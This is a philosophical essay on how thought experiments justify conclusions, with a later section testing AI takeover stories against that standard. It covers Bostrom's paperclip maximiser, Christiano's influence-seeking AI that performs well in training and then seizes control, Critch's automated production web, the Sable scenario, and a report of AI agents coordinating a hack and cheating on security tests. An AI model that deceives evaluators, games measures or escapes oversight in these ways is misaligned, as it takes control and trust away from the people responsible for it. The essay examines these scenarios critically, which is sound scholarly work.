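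Tamar Gendler defends a position between these two. Her *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998) argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scenario can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. Readers of Galileo ask themselves what they would expect if they tied the stones together, and their answer makes the logically possible ways for Simplicio to avoid the conclusion seem unbelievable.

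An older example, from Simon Stevin, shows what imagination can add. A chain hangs over the top of a frictionless wedge whose two sides may differ in steepness, and we want to know whether it will slide. Stevin joins the ends with extra links underneath to make a closed loop. If the loop began to slide, it would slide forever, which everyone feels sure can't happen. So the loop stays still, and so does the original chain. Few people would think of adding the links if all they had was a list of facts about chains and slopes.

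Norton can accept all of this as an account of how people find an argument. Once they have found it, the conclusion depends on the premise that perpetual motion is impossible, and anyone can check the argument. He asks Gendler why we should trust the answers people give when they ask themselves what they would expect, unless those answers also follow from something they know. Camilleri (2014), in *Toward a constructivist epistemology of thought experiments in science*, partly agrees with both. He thinks that performing a thought experiment can't be reduced to standard inferences, but that a logical argument emerges as someone works it through. This seems right for Stevin's chain. It also favours Norton on what other people should believe, because they can inspect the argument but not the original thinker's imagination.

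Nancy Nersessian thinks that people perform thought experiments with their everyday ability to build mental models, which lets them imagine and anticipate events. The narrative works like instructions for building a model, which the person then runs to see the result. Norton replies with a simple example from cognitive science. If a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right, we can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. He argues that the picture is reliable only because left and right work that way in reality, so the model contains a rule of inference.

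We can also run a mental model of something impossible. Norton imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows electricity left over. This machine is easy to picture but violates the conservation of energy, so the vividness of a model is no evidence that it is correct. Nersessian may well be right about how people think, since Norton doesn't claim to settle the psychology.

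### Four results, none of them a probability

Thought experiments can serve several purposes. Galileo's thought experiment about stones exposes a contradiction. This result is strong because readers only have to notice that they have accepted claims that can't all be true, rather than judge a strange case.

Judith Thomson's violinist case is a counterexample to the claim that a right to life always includes a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. In it, music lovers kidnap you and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. They argue that disconnecting him would be wrong because it would kill an innocent person with a right to life. Thomson expects you to think that staying would be generous but that you may leave. If you may, the claim is false, and an argument against abortion that assumes it is unsound. A single counterexample,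 however bizarre, is enough to refute a claim about all cases, but not a claim about most cases.

Other thought experiments show that something is possible. Cooper's *Thought Experiments* (2005) proposes a general test, under which a scenario is possible if working through it produces a consistent model, and impossible if no consistent model can exist. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature that guards a door between a hot box of gas and a cold one. It lets fast molecules into the hot box and slow ones into the cold box, so heat flows from cold to hot, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In Maxwell's theory, heat consists of moving molecules, and nothing about their motion rules this out.

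But the thought experiment doesn't establish how often heat flows from cold to hot without the creature's help. We have to calculate that. In a simpler case, where 100 molecules wander at random between two equal boxes, they could all end up in the left-hand box, but the chance of finding them there at a given moment is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰, so it will never happen in practice.

A thought experiment can also help people understand a causal mechanism. To explain how the moon can be falling towards the Earth and yet never land, Isaac Newton imagined a cannon on a high mountain that fires each ball harder than the last. Each ball lands further away, until one travels so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. That ball circles the Earth, as the moon does. The cannon adds little evidence, because we could reach the same conclusion by calculation, but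 it helps readers see how gravity can both pull a ball to the ground and keep the moon in orbit.

None of these results is a probability. Someone who thought an event impossible and then accepts a demonstration that it isn't should give it some chance above zero, but that chance could be one in ten or one in a trillion. Estimating it requires something more, such as a record of similar cases or a model with measured quantities in it. Understanding a mechanism has the same limitation. We can learn from Newton's cannon how an orbit works, but not how many bodies in the solar system have one.

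### Doubts about imagined cases

The philosopher Stephen Yablo has examined whether what we can conceive is really possible. We can easily imagine some impossible things, such as Norton's motor. The set of all sets also seems harmless to people without training in logic, but it leads to contradictions in ordinary set theory. Lucretius made the reverse mistake when he argued that space must be infinite. If space had an edge, he reasoned, someone could throw a spear at it. Either the spear would fly through or something beyond the edge would stop it, so there would be more space either way. He couldn't conceive of a finite space without an edge, but we can, just as we can picture an ant walking around a finite circle without ever coming to an end.

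Conceiving of something can still be evidence that it is possible, despite these failures. In each case, someone stopped asking questions too early. The motor looks possible until we ask where the extra energy comes from, and Lucretius considered only two kinds of space. A scenario that has held up under many such questions is better evidence of possibility than one that came to mind easily. But it is hard to be sure we have Cooper's consistent model, since a contradiction may lie in a part that nobody has worked out.

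Kathleen Wilkes thought that many philosophers leave too much of the background out of their thought experiments. She was particularly suspicious of Derek Parfit's stories in which a person splits in two like an amoeba, which he used to argue that survival matters more than identity. Wilkes replied that we wouldn't know what to say if we met such a person. The laws that make us human depend on one another, so an author can't change one and assume the rest stay the same. Suppose a person makes a promise and then splits. Whether both halves must keep it might depend on how often people in that world split and whether they see it coming. If splitting were common, people would have invented promises that allowed for it. The story leaves out these facts, so readers fill them in from our own world, where nobody splits.

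Wilkes concluded that philosophers' thought experiments should stick to science fact and never break a known law of nature. That goes too far, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. We can learn a good deal by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, because we can use the equations to work out what to change and what to hold fixed. Wilkes's criticism is strongest where no equations exist and the answer depends on customs or motives.

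Even when the background is complete, readers may judge the case badly. Edouard Machery doubts judgements about unusual cases. People learn to use words like "know" and "person" in ordinary life, so their verdicts may not be reliable far outside it. Suppose a woman reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but does she know what time it is? Philosophers have used cases like this to refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Experiments have since found that some philosophical intuitions vary between demographic groups and are affected by factors that should be irrelevant.

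Stephen Stich, one of the best-known researchers in this area, and a co-author think it goes much too far to conclude that intuitions are useless as evidence. It would be hard to know anything without relying on some of them. Doubts about intuition also matter more for some thought experiments than for others. Thomson's violinist depends entirely on the reader's verdict, so disagreement is a serious problem for it. Galileo's argument is less vulnerable to such doubts because it needs only premises that Simplicio has already accepted. Readers who think their judgement fails in strange cases therefore have most reason to be cautious about counterexamples like Thomson's.

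Daniel Dennett calls stories built to produce a particular reaction "intuition pumps", and thinks philosophers often abuse them, though seldom deliberately. His best-known target is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a room without any. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like, and Jackson concludes that the physical facts left something out. Dennett replaces the tomato with a banana painted bright blue. His Mary isn't fooled and says at once that bananas are yellow, because someone who knew every physical fact about colour would also know how each colour would affect her.

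People find Dennett's version harder to accept than Jackson's, and it doesn't prove that Mary learns nothing, but it doesn't need to. The encyclopedia compares a rival version to an alternative account of the evidence in a criminal trial, which only has to be plausible enough to create a reasonable doubt. Jackson's readers probably imagined someone who knew a lot about colour, which is easier than imagining someone who knew everything about it.

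Dennett also complains that thought experiments rest on naive everyday concepts, whereas real science often ends in surprises. But Galileo used only everyday concepts when he described a sailor below deck who tosses a ball and watches birds fly. The sailor can't tell whether the ship is in port or moving steadily over a calm sea, and that result is still part of relativity.

His more useful advice is to vary each detail of a story and see whether the reaction changes. In Thomson's violinist case, many people will think you ought to stay if the violinist needs you for nine minutes instead of nine months. If you volunteered to be connected and then changed your mind, leaving looks worse than if the music lovers had kidnapped you. The claim that a right to life always includes a right to another person's body still fails, but these changes show that the original verdict depended on the long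 duration and the kidnapping, so it can't support a conclusion about every pregnancy.

### Fiction as a thought experiment

Catherine Elgin argues that readers can understand the world better after finishing a novel, even though novels aren't literally true or meant to be. Their feeling of having learned something is puzzling if learning consists only of acquiring true beliefs. In her view, a laboratory experiment selects some features of the world and displays them clearly, and thought experiments and novels do the same with invented material.

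Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* can be read as a thought experiment. Huck believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he helps him anyway. If readers think Huck acts well, they have a counterexample to the claim that people act well only when they do what they believe to be right. Huck need not have existed for the counterexample to work, but a person like him must be possible, and several hundred pages of character and setting give readers more reason to accept this than a two-line summary would.

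*The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) argues that long, emotionally powerful narratives with seemingly irrelevant details help readers appraise the consequences of a philosophical idea better than thought experiments do. This conflicts with Norton's view that details contribute nothing to the evidence if we can change them without affecting the outcome. He says that Einstein's elevator, for example, could be wood, steel or brass. Both views can be right if the details help readers notice a consequence that they can then defend without citing those details. A reader moved by Huck's decision should be able to say which belief about morality it refutes. If the reader can only report a feeling, the novel may have changed their mind without giving them a reason.

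Like novelists, philosophers who invent their own cases decide what happens in them, so no experiment can surprise them with a different outcome. Norton notes that supporters of virtually every scientific theory, including profoundly false ones, have had little trouble finding thought experiments in its favour.

### Five tests of rigour

These arguments suggest five tests for an imagined case:

1. **The author states the claim that the case is testing.** Galileo's stones are a good test of whether greater weight always means greater speed and a poor test of whether density matters.
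2. **We can rewrite the case as an argument.** This is Norton's requirement, and it forces the author to write down premises that a story can leave unspoken. A valid argument can still have false premises. Stuart, in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016), goes further and argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense.
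3. **We can remove incidental detail.** The conclusion should survive if the elevator is wood instead of brass. Details may help readers reach the conclusion, as the defenders of fiction say, but the conclusion shouldn't depend on them once they get there.
4. **The result survives variation.** Here we change the details that might matter, one at a time, as Dennett advises. If the result changes, the author has to narrow the claim, as with the volunteer and the violinist.
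5. **The author specifies the background conditions.** Wilkes's question about what else would be different belongs here, and so does Galileo's air. Anyone who repeats his argument without saying whether the stones are in air or a vacuum has left out something that affects the answer.

The third and fifth tests are in tension because one requires less detail and the other more. A detail should stay if changing it would change the result, but authors can't always tell in advance whether it would. For example, nobody needed to mention air resistance when describing two falling balls until someone asked why the heavier one landed two finger-widths ahead.

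## AI takeover stories examined as thought experiments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom invented a story short enough to put through all five tests in a few lines. Someone builds an extremely intelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It keeps getting better at this and eventually turns the whole planet, including the people, into paperclips and paperclip factories.

The paperclip maximiser tests the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being will have good goals. The argument is that intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and that a being could have this skill whatever its end, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good ends. The example would work as well with stamps, but changing the amount matters more. An AI with the goal of making exactly a hundred paperclips would still be a counterexample to the claim, but it would have much less reason to dismantle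 the planet. The disaster therefore depends on a goal without a limit and an AI with enough power to pursue it, while the conclusion about intelligence doesn't depend on either.

Some people believe that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it. They would say that a brilliant AI with no interest in ethics is impossible, like a motor that powers itself. But they have to show what the contradiction is, which is much harder for the AI than for the motor. Even if Bostrom is right that a brilliant AI could have a terrible goal, we can't infer from this what goals the AIs that companies train will have.

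### Christiano's two failures

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how AI systems might come to have the wrong goals and why people might fail to notice. He offered it as a more realistic alternative to the usual picture, in which one malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

The first part doesn't require any AI to rebel. Trial and error works well when we can quickly measure success. For example, I can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work, but I can't use trial and error to learn how to help him decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes people much better at winning votes but doesn't improve their ability to decide how to vote as much.

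Companies, police forces and legislatures then use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and pressing people not to complain. Investors who try to do good with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. For a while people fix such problems with better measures and new rules. But the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so they need AI to correct it, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

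Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. Preventing 200 crimes would cut reports from 600 to 480. Making the reporting form so tedious that only 40% of victims finish it would cut reports to 400 without preventing any crimes. An AI that searches for the policy with the fewest reports will choose the tedious form.

This part of the story is a good counterexample to the claim that people could lose control only to an AI that is trying to take it, but it is less convincing as evidence that they would. The city could also survey residents about crimes they had suffered, reported or not, as Britain and the United States already do. An AI would then have to manipulate the survey too, and the city could respond with another check. The conclusion that people would lose control depends on the empirical claim that measures get worse faster than people can repair them.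 Christiano gives reasons for this claim but no data. He accepts that people could legitimately argue about whether the purposes of these AI systems would be much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, so calling the result a catastrophe also requires a value judgement.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of policies (ways of deciding what to do) and keeps the ones that score well. An influence-seeking policy that understood its situation would score well, because performing well is a way to gain influence. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain it.

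At first the influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one misbehaves openly, as when an automated company steals money and disappears. Eventually society depends so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures deepen the crisis, and more systems face conditions unlike anything in their training. The influence-seekers no longer gain anything by behaving well. After the crisis, people are left with many powerful systems that they can't get rid of.

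As a numbered argument, the second part looks like this:

1. Developers train AI systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. (Essential, empirical)
2. Some of these systems seek influence. (Essential, empirical)
3. An influence-seeking system that understands its situation will perform well in training, because that is how it gains influence. (Essential, conceptual)
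4. No other method detects or removes enough of the influence-seekers. (Essential, empirical)
5. A few systems misbehave openly, but nothing happens that alarms people enough to change course. (Incidental, empirical)
6. People come to depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. (Essential, empirical)
7. A war, disaster or cyberattack sets off the first failures. (Incidental, empirical)
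8. Once recovery is impossible, influence-seekers gain more by taking control than by behaving well, and enough of them act on this at about the same time. (Essential, partly conceptual)

Therefore people permanently lose control of their society.

The ending would be the same without the early misbehaviour or the war. Christiano describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nobody carries it out. He also says it doesn't matter whether the influence-seeking happens inside one computer or across a whole economy. He thinks the same problems would arise inside a single AI company if AI progress were very fast. He ends by saying that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". He is therefore asking readers to accept the essential steps and treat everything else as an example.

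The conceptual step, that an influence-seeker will perform well in training, is the one we can best assess by reasoning alone. It is sound if the system plans far enough ahead and knows that good scores will get it deployed. The argument shows that we can't identify an influence-seeker by its scores, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The same limit applies to the story of an AI that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

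Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seekers would appear. One reason for worry is that many different goals would make influence useful, while few would match what the developers intended. If 99 of every 100 high-scoring policies were influence-seeking, a developer who picked one at random would almost certainly get an influence-seeker. But training changes a policy a little at a time rather than picking one at random, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. Christiano offers this as a reason for reassurance, but replies that if the system's grasp of its goal is still imperfect at that point, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as slightly improving its understanding of the goal. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by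 default, and possible but less likely that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

The story also needs every method of suppression to fail. Christiano argues that whoever tries to catch influence-seekers has to understand something that the influence-seekers don't. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the guards must be AI systems too, and training could turn them into influence-seekers. That is a real difficulty, but guards can have advantages other than intelligence. They can put a system in the same situation a thousand times, inspect its internal workings, or test it without warning. Whether these advantages would be enough is an empirical question, and the answer could change from one generation of AI to the next.

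Christiano explained the dependence on AI more fully in his 2021 interview with AXRP. He imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People couldn't easily reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them. By then, almost all the "people" doing anything would be AI systems that didn't want to go back. The scenario makes it easier to see how a society could pass a point of no return without anyone choosing to. It assumes that people would delegate that much and keep no working alternative.

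The last step is the hardest to judge. Influence-seekers that all wait until recovery is impossible must also make similar judgments about when that is. If one moves too early, people may catch it and start looking for others. The systems might also want incompatible things, and some would then do better by helping people stop their rivals. Christiano answers that a crisis could make many systems fail together. If we change the story so that they fail one at a time over ten years, the conclusion no longer follows.

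### Critch's web of companies

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a path to human extinction that doesn't depend on any one AI or company. ("Multipolar" means having several AI-enabled powers instead of one.) The story starts with software that helps managers run their companies. The software works so well that it replaces many of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company, and most of them have replaced all their human workers.

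Each company roughly aims to maximise production, although nobody can read its exact objective from the software. People get plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves governments without a paper trail to audit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A legal case against the companies is hard to build because American antitrust law focuses on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

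Critch then tells the story three more times and changes who does what:

| Version | How it starts | What changes | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software that makes business decisions | Companies automate management before engineering and bypass the banks | Years |
| Engineering first | Software that writes code | Companies automate engineering before management | Years |
| Banks adapt | Software that makes business decisions | Banks automate too. Governments demand reports, but countries with looser rules boom and others follow them | Years |
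| Flash economy | Free bargaining software, released to promote a digital currency | Programs that trade on their own run news sites, hire companies and give away houses | Self-copying factories begin to cover the Earth in the second year |

All four stories end the same way because, according to Critch, competitive pressure keeps pushing towards faster production no matter who is producing. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives, even if different people lead at different times.

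He makes the same point with two short war stories. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation for an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert human officers who have orders to retaliate. In both versions, a false alarm kills everyone. Better alarms would help, but the disaster also depends on the two countries having chosen to deter each other with threats.

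The variations show that the story would end the same way even if banks adapted or engineers lost their jobs before managers, which answers objections to those details. They also support Critch's practical point that if the pressure comes from competition, fixing or shutting down a single company won't remove it. He recommends both making AI systems that strongly prefer human survival and reducing the competitive pressure.

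Critch's four stories can't be counted as four observations, because he decided how each one would end. He also assumed in all four that those who automate less lose out to competitors, that governments fail to act in time, and that the companies' objectives differ from what people need. The variations show that the ending doesn't depend on the details he changed, but they can't show that these shared assumptions are true.

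Suppose each automated company in Critch's production web story did what its shareholders wanted. The companies would compete just as hard and might automate just as quickly, but their shareholders would want enough oxygen to breathe. Disaster would still be possible, because each company might prefer to go on polluting while its rivals stopped. People would then have to enforce a common rule, perhaps with help from very capable AI. Governments have sometimes managed this. In 1987 they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies were making money from them. This doesn't prove that governments could control a production web, but it shows that competition doesn't always defeat regulation. For Critch's story to end as it does, the companies must therefore also be misaligned, or governments must do far worse than they did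 over ozone.

The fast version includes many details that the argument doesn't need, such as free yachts for homeowners and religious leaders who call the new economy a miracle, though these help explain why nobody objects in time. Each factory produces five more every day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become about 13 billion in thirteen days (6¹³). Supplies of energy, metal and transport would slow this growth long before then and so determine how much time people had to respond, but the story includes little about these background conditions.

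### Predicting the loss without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares don't think an argument for AI catastrophe needs to describe how the catastrophe would happen. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can expect to lose even though they can't say which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict every move of the stronger player would be just as strong.

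This is certainly true of chess. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A gap of 700 points gives an expected score of about 0.017. We can calculate this without knowing anything about openings.

But the ratings come from a long record of games in which both players start with equal armies. The result changes if the stronger player starts with too few pieces. A beginner who has learned the standard technique can checkmate the best chess program in the world if the beginner has a king and queen and the program has only a king. Humanity currently controls nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, and an AI would begin with whatever access people gave it. To apply the analogy, we need to know how much the AI could obtain and how quickly, in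 addition to knowing that it is cleverer. That requires some account of the path to a takeover, though not every move.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which a company called Galvanic develops Sable, an AI that reasons in lists of numbers instead of human language. Galvanic sets it to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable develops strange preferences that nobody intended, expands its power, and eventually causes a pandemic in several waves. The story ends in human extinction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a later video version dropped some of these details to make the plot simpler and more like current AI, which suggests that those details were incidental.

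In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares state that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They accept that its exact path is very unlikely, but they think the outcome can be easier to predict than the path if nearly every path leads there. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they give three other ways their story could have begun. A sudden breakthrough might make AI learn much more efficiently, or progress might stall for years before someone found a better method. Or AI might spread slowly through the economy without a breakthrough, while people patched each problem, until AIs acting together could remove them from power.

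Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a realistic story would be less convincing than theirs. Someone in 1925 who heard an accurate account of today's social media and obesity would find it full of odd and unnecessary details. So they chose a story that is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Their explanation is helpful because readers might otherwise treat a smooth plot as evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, might be even more convincing than one. But their claim is about almost all possible futures, and authors don't choose stories at random. A hundred disaster stories by people who expect disaster would show that there are many ways to imagine it. Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write a detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Readers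 can agree only if they already accept the book's arguments about how difficult alignment is and how powerful AI would become. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this, and say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. By Norton's standard, removing the Sable story would therefore not weaken the evidence.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, calls the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and complains that its premises are unexamined. The second complaint matters more, because a series of possible steps can't show that nearly every future ends the same way.

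### Whether a conceivable disaster tells anyone what to do

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, object that AI safety researchers, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky in his earlier work, describe loss of control too vaguely. In their view, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's accounts concentrate on showing that a catastrophe is conceivable and give no guidance for action. Other accounts warn that an AI's goals could conflict with human interests but don't specify how the AI would then cause large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar worry that readers who don't expect a sudden leap in AI will conclude that they can wait for clearer signs of danger. They propose a more specific danger, autonomous military hacking systems that escape control, and recommend defences against it, such as non-computerised backups for vital services.

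Knowing a disaster is possible doesn't tell anyone which precaution to take. An engineer protecting a water supply needs to know whether the attack will come through its computers or its pipes. Critch's story gives some such guidance by drawing attention to competition and to how governments would trace the companies' transactions.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their argument does recommend an action, which is not to build superintelligent AI. That advice doesn't depend on knowing how the AI would win. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) incidentally supports this reply. It breaks a fictional takeover into a hazard (a superintelligent AI), an event (the AI makes biological weapons and drones) and a consequence (human extinction). Most of the precautions it proposes come before the event, such as halting development when AI gets close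 to dangerous levels of automated research. Adopting that policy would require little detail about the weapons.

The value of describing a path to takeover depends on which defences a reader thinks could work. Readers who believe nothing can stop a superintelligent AI once it exists need only a reason not to build it, but those who think monitoring, better security or international agreements might help need to know where in the path each would apply. These readers also disagree about how much evidence to demand before acting, since halting development would cost far more than installing backup pumps.

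### Models that leave out the danger

If stories are too loose, researchers could try to study the danger with mathematics. In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue that this may be extraordinarily difficult. They consider an extreme version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In the extreme version, virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the limit. They take no position on whether this is true.

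A typical argument for the extreme version starts from the claim that nobody can specify perfectly what people value. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to change its surroundings, because it could use almost anything as a resource. Enough change would kill people, who depend on their surroundings to stay alive. The argument also holds that restrictions would fail against a sufficiently powerful AI. If we drew a chalk circle around a robot and told it to stay inside, it might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or find some trick we hadn't thought of.

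Kovarik and his co-authors use a rocket example to explain what a model would need to include before it could test this argument. Alice points her rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A rough model that includes the Moon's motion might settle their disagreement, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however precise its other figures are.

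A model of AI risk can't give the AI one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", because part of the argument is that such concepts are hard to specify. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also give the AI at least one way around restrictions, such as people to persuade, the ability to copy itself, or effects that the model's designers didn't foresee. Those designers must also have tried to represent reality. An online conference venue doesn't meet these requirements because its furniture does nothing, and a boat-racing game doesn't because crashing a boat doesn't cause human extinction.

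Each requirement makes the model more complicated. To prove anything, experts would also need to find a nearly optimal strategy for the AI and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems that leave out the conditions that matter, but not for a perfect simulation of the world that includes them. Experiments might avoid the mathematics, but they could require building the powerful AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

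This is a good reason not to be reassured by a simple model in which nothing goes wrong, but it isn't a reason to believe in the danger, since such a model would also show nothing wrong if the danger didn't exist. The conclusion is also tentative, because the extreme version of Goodhart's law concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, and because researchers might make progress by splitting the problem into smaller parts and modelling each one separately.

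The argument is also a problem for the chess analogy. Kovarik and his co-authors mention that chess is an accurate model of itself but not of a war between medieval kingdoms. A chess program can't bribe its opponent or saw up the board, so the analogy leaves out some ways an AI might win. It also gives both sides equal armies, which may overstate the AI's chances. Stories such as Christiano's and Critch's take place in something like the real world, with people to bribe and machines to dismantle, but they have a different weakness: the author decides what the AI does, and nobody can calculate whether an AI would really do that.

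### Checking a premise against events

We can still check some of the premises separately. Whether an influence-seeker would perform well in training is a matter of argument. Researchers could test whether training produces influence-seekers by giving AI systems access that their task doesn't require and seeing what they do with it. They could test whether guards can find influence-seekers by having one team train an AI to hide an aim and another try to discover it. The claim that people couldn't recover from a mass failure is harder to check, because the only complete test would be the disaster itself. But a hospital or a bank could run a partial test by switching off its AI for a day and seeing what stopped working.

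Events can also test the premises of these stories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days and through an unauthorised message board. Their findings do not test whether AI systems would seek lasting influence, escape determined attempts to remove them, or act together once society could no longer recover. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests, which is closer to Christiano's story about measurable goals than to his story about influence-seekers. But the METR investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part. They did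 not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

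## The view that scenarios are for planning, not prediction

Scenario planners write several stories about the future, without claiming that any of them will come true, and then look for actions that would work reasonably well in most of them. For example, a government that doesn't know whether AI progress will stall or speed up can ask whether better protection for its power grid would help either way.

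The case for planning AI policy with scenarios starts from doubts about forecasting. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, points out that experts disagree widely about AI and change their answers when a survey rewords the question. Forecasters often start from how often similar events have happened, but AGI has no precedent. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had barely beaten chance, although an analysis of other AI questions found that they did better. Convergence Analysis still wants forecasts, but it doesn't want planners to rely on only one.

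### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The method came out of Herman Kahn's work on nuclear strategy in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had no past cases from which to estimate how one might start or end. Instead, he wrote out imaginary sequences of events and called them "scenarios", a word borrowed from film. He wanted officials to notice where one decision would force another, however likely or unlikely the whole sequence was.

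Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adapted the idea for business. Shell was used to planning from a single forecast. Wack's team noticed that the oil-producing countries had good reasons to hold back supply, and in 1972 the team showed senior managers several possible futures, including some in which the price of oil rose sharply. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States. By early 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

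Admirers of the method say that Shell adapted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about such a shock, but how much the scenarios contributed is disputed. Wack hadn't predicted the war, and a team that presents several futures has several chances to look prescient. He later wrote in the Harvard Business Review that the 1972 scenarios had interested people but failed to change behaviour in much of the company. Much of the history also comes from people who worked on the scenarios, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without them. Better evidence would have to come from experiments that compare people who use scenarios with people who don't.

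### Cutting nine million futures to a handful

To build a set of scenarios, planners first list the uncertainties that would change what they should do. They give each one a few possible values and list every combination. Then they remove the contradictory ones and write up a few of the rest as stories.

A small example from Convergence Analysis combines three timelines for AGI (about five years, about twenty, or beyond any period that matters for planning) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe (easy, moderately hard or very hard), which gives nine futures. Looking at all nine is useful because the variables interact. Someone who expects safety to be very hard will want AGI to come late, but someone who expects it to be easy may want it soon. A planner who considered timing and difficulty separately would miss this.

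The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. A planner who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than eighteen years.

The simplest remedy is to ask cruder questions. If all ten variables are yes-or-no questions, there are only 1,024 combinations. Planners can also check pairs of values instead of whole futures, a technique from morphological analysis. Ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to check. Each one found impossible rules out 390,625 futures. For example, a planner who decides that a global ban on large AI models can't coexist with an open race to build them can skip every future that contains both.

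Convergence Analysis describes two studies that dealt with the number of possible scenarios in other ways. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work as AI developed, and their variables gave 486 combinations. They mostly examined the variables one at a time, which is manageable but misses how they interact. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each variable and used software to find four clusters in the answers, which became their scenarios. As Convergence Analysis notes, these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts, and planners turned to scenarios because they distrusted those forecasts.

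### Five futures for European policymakers

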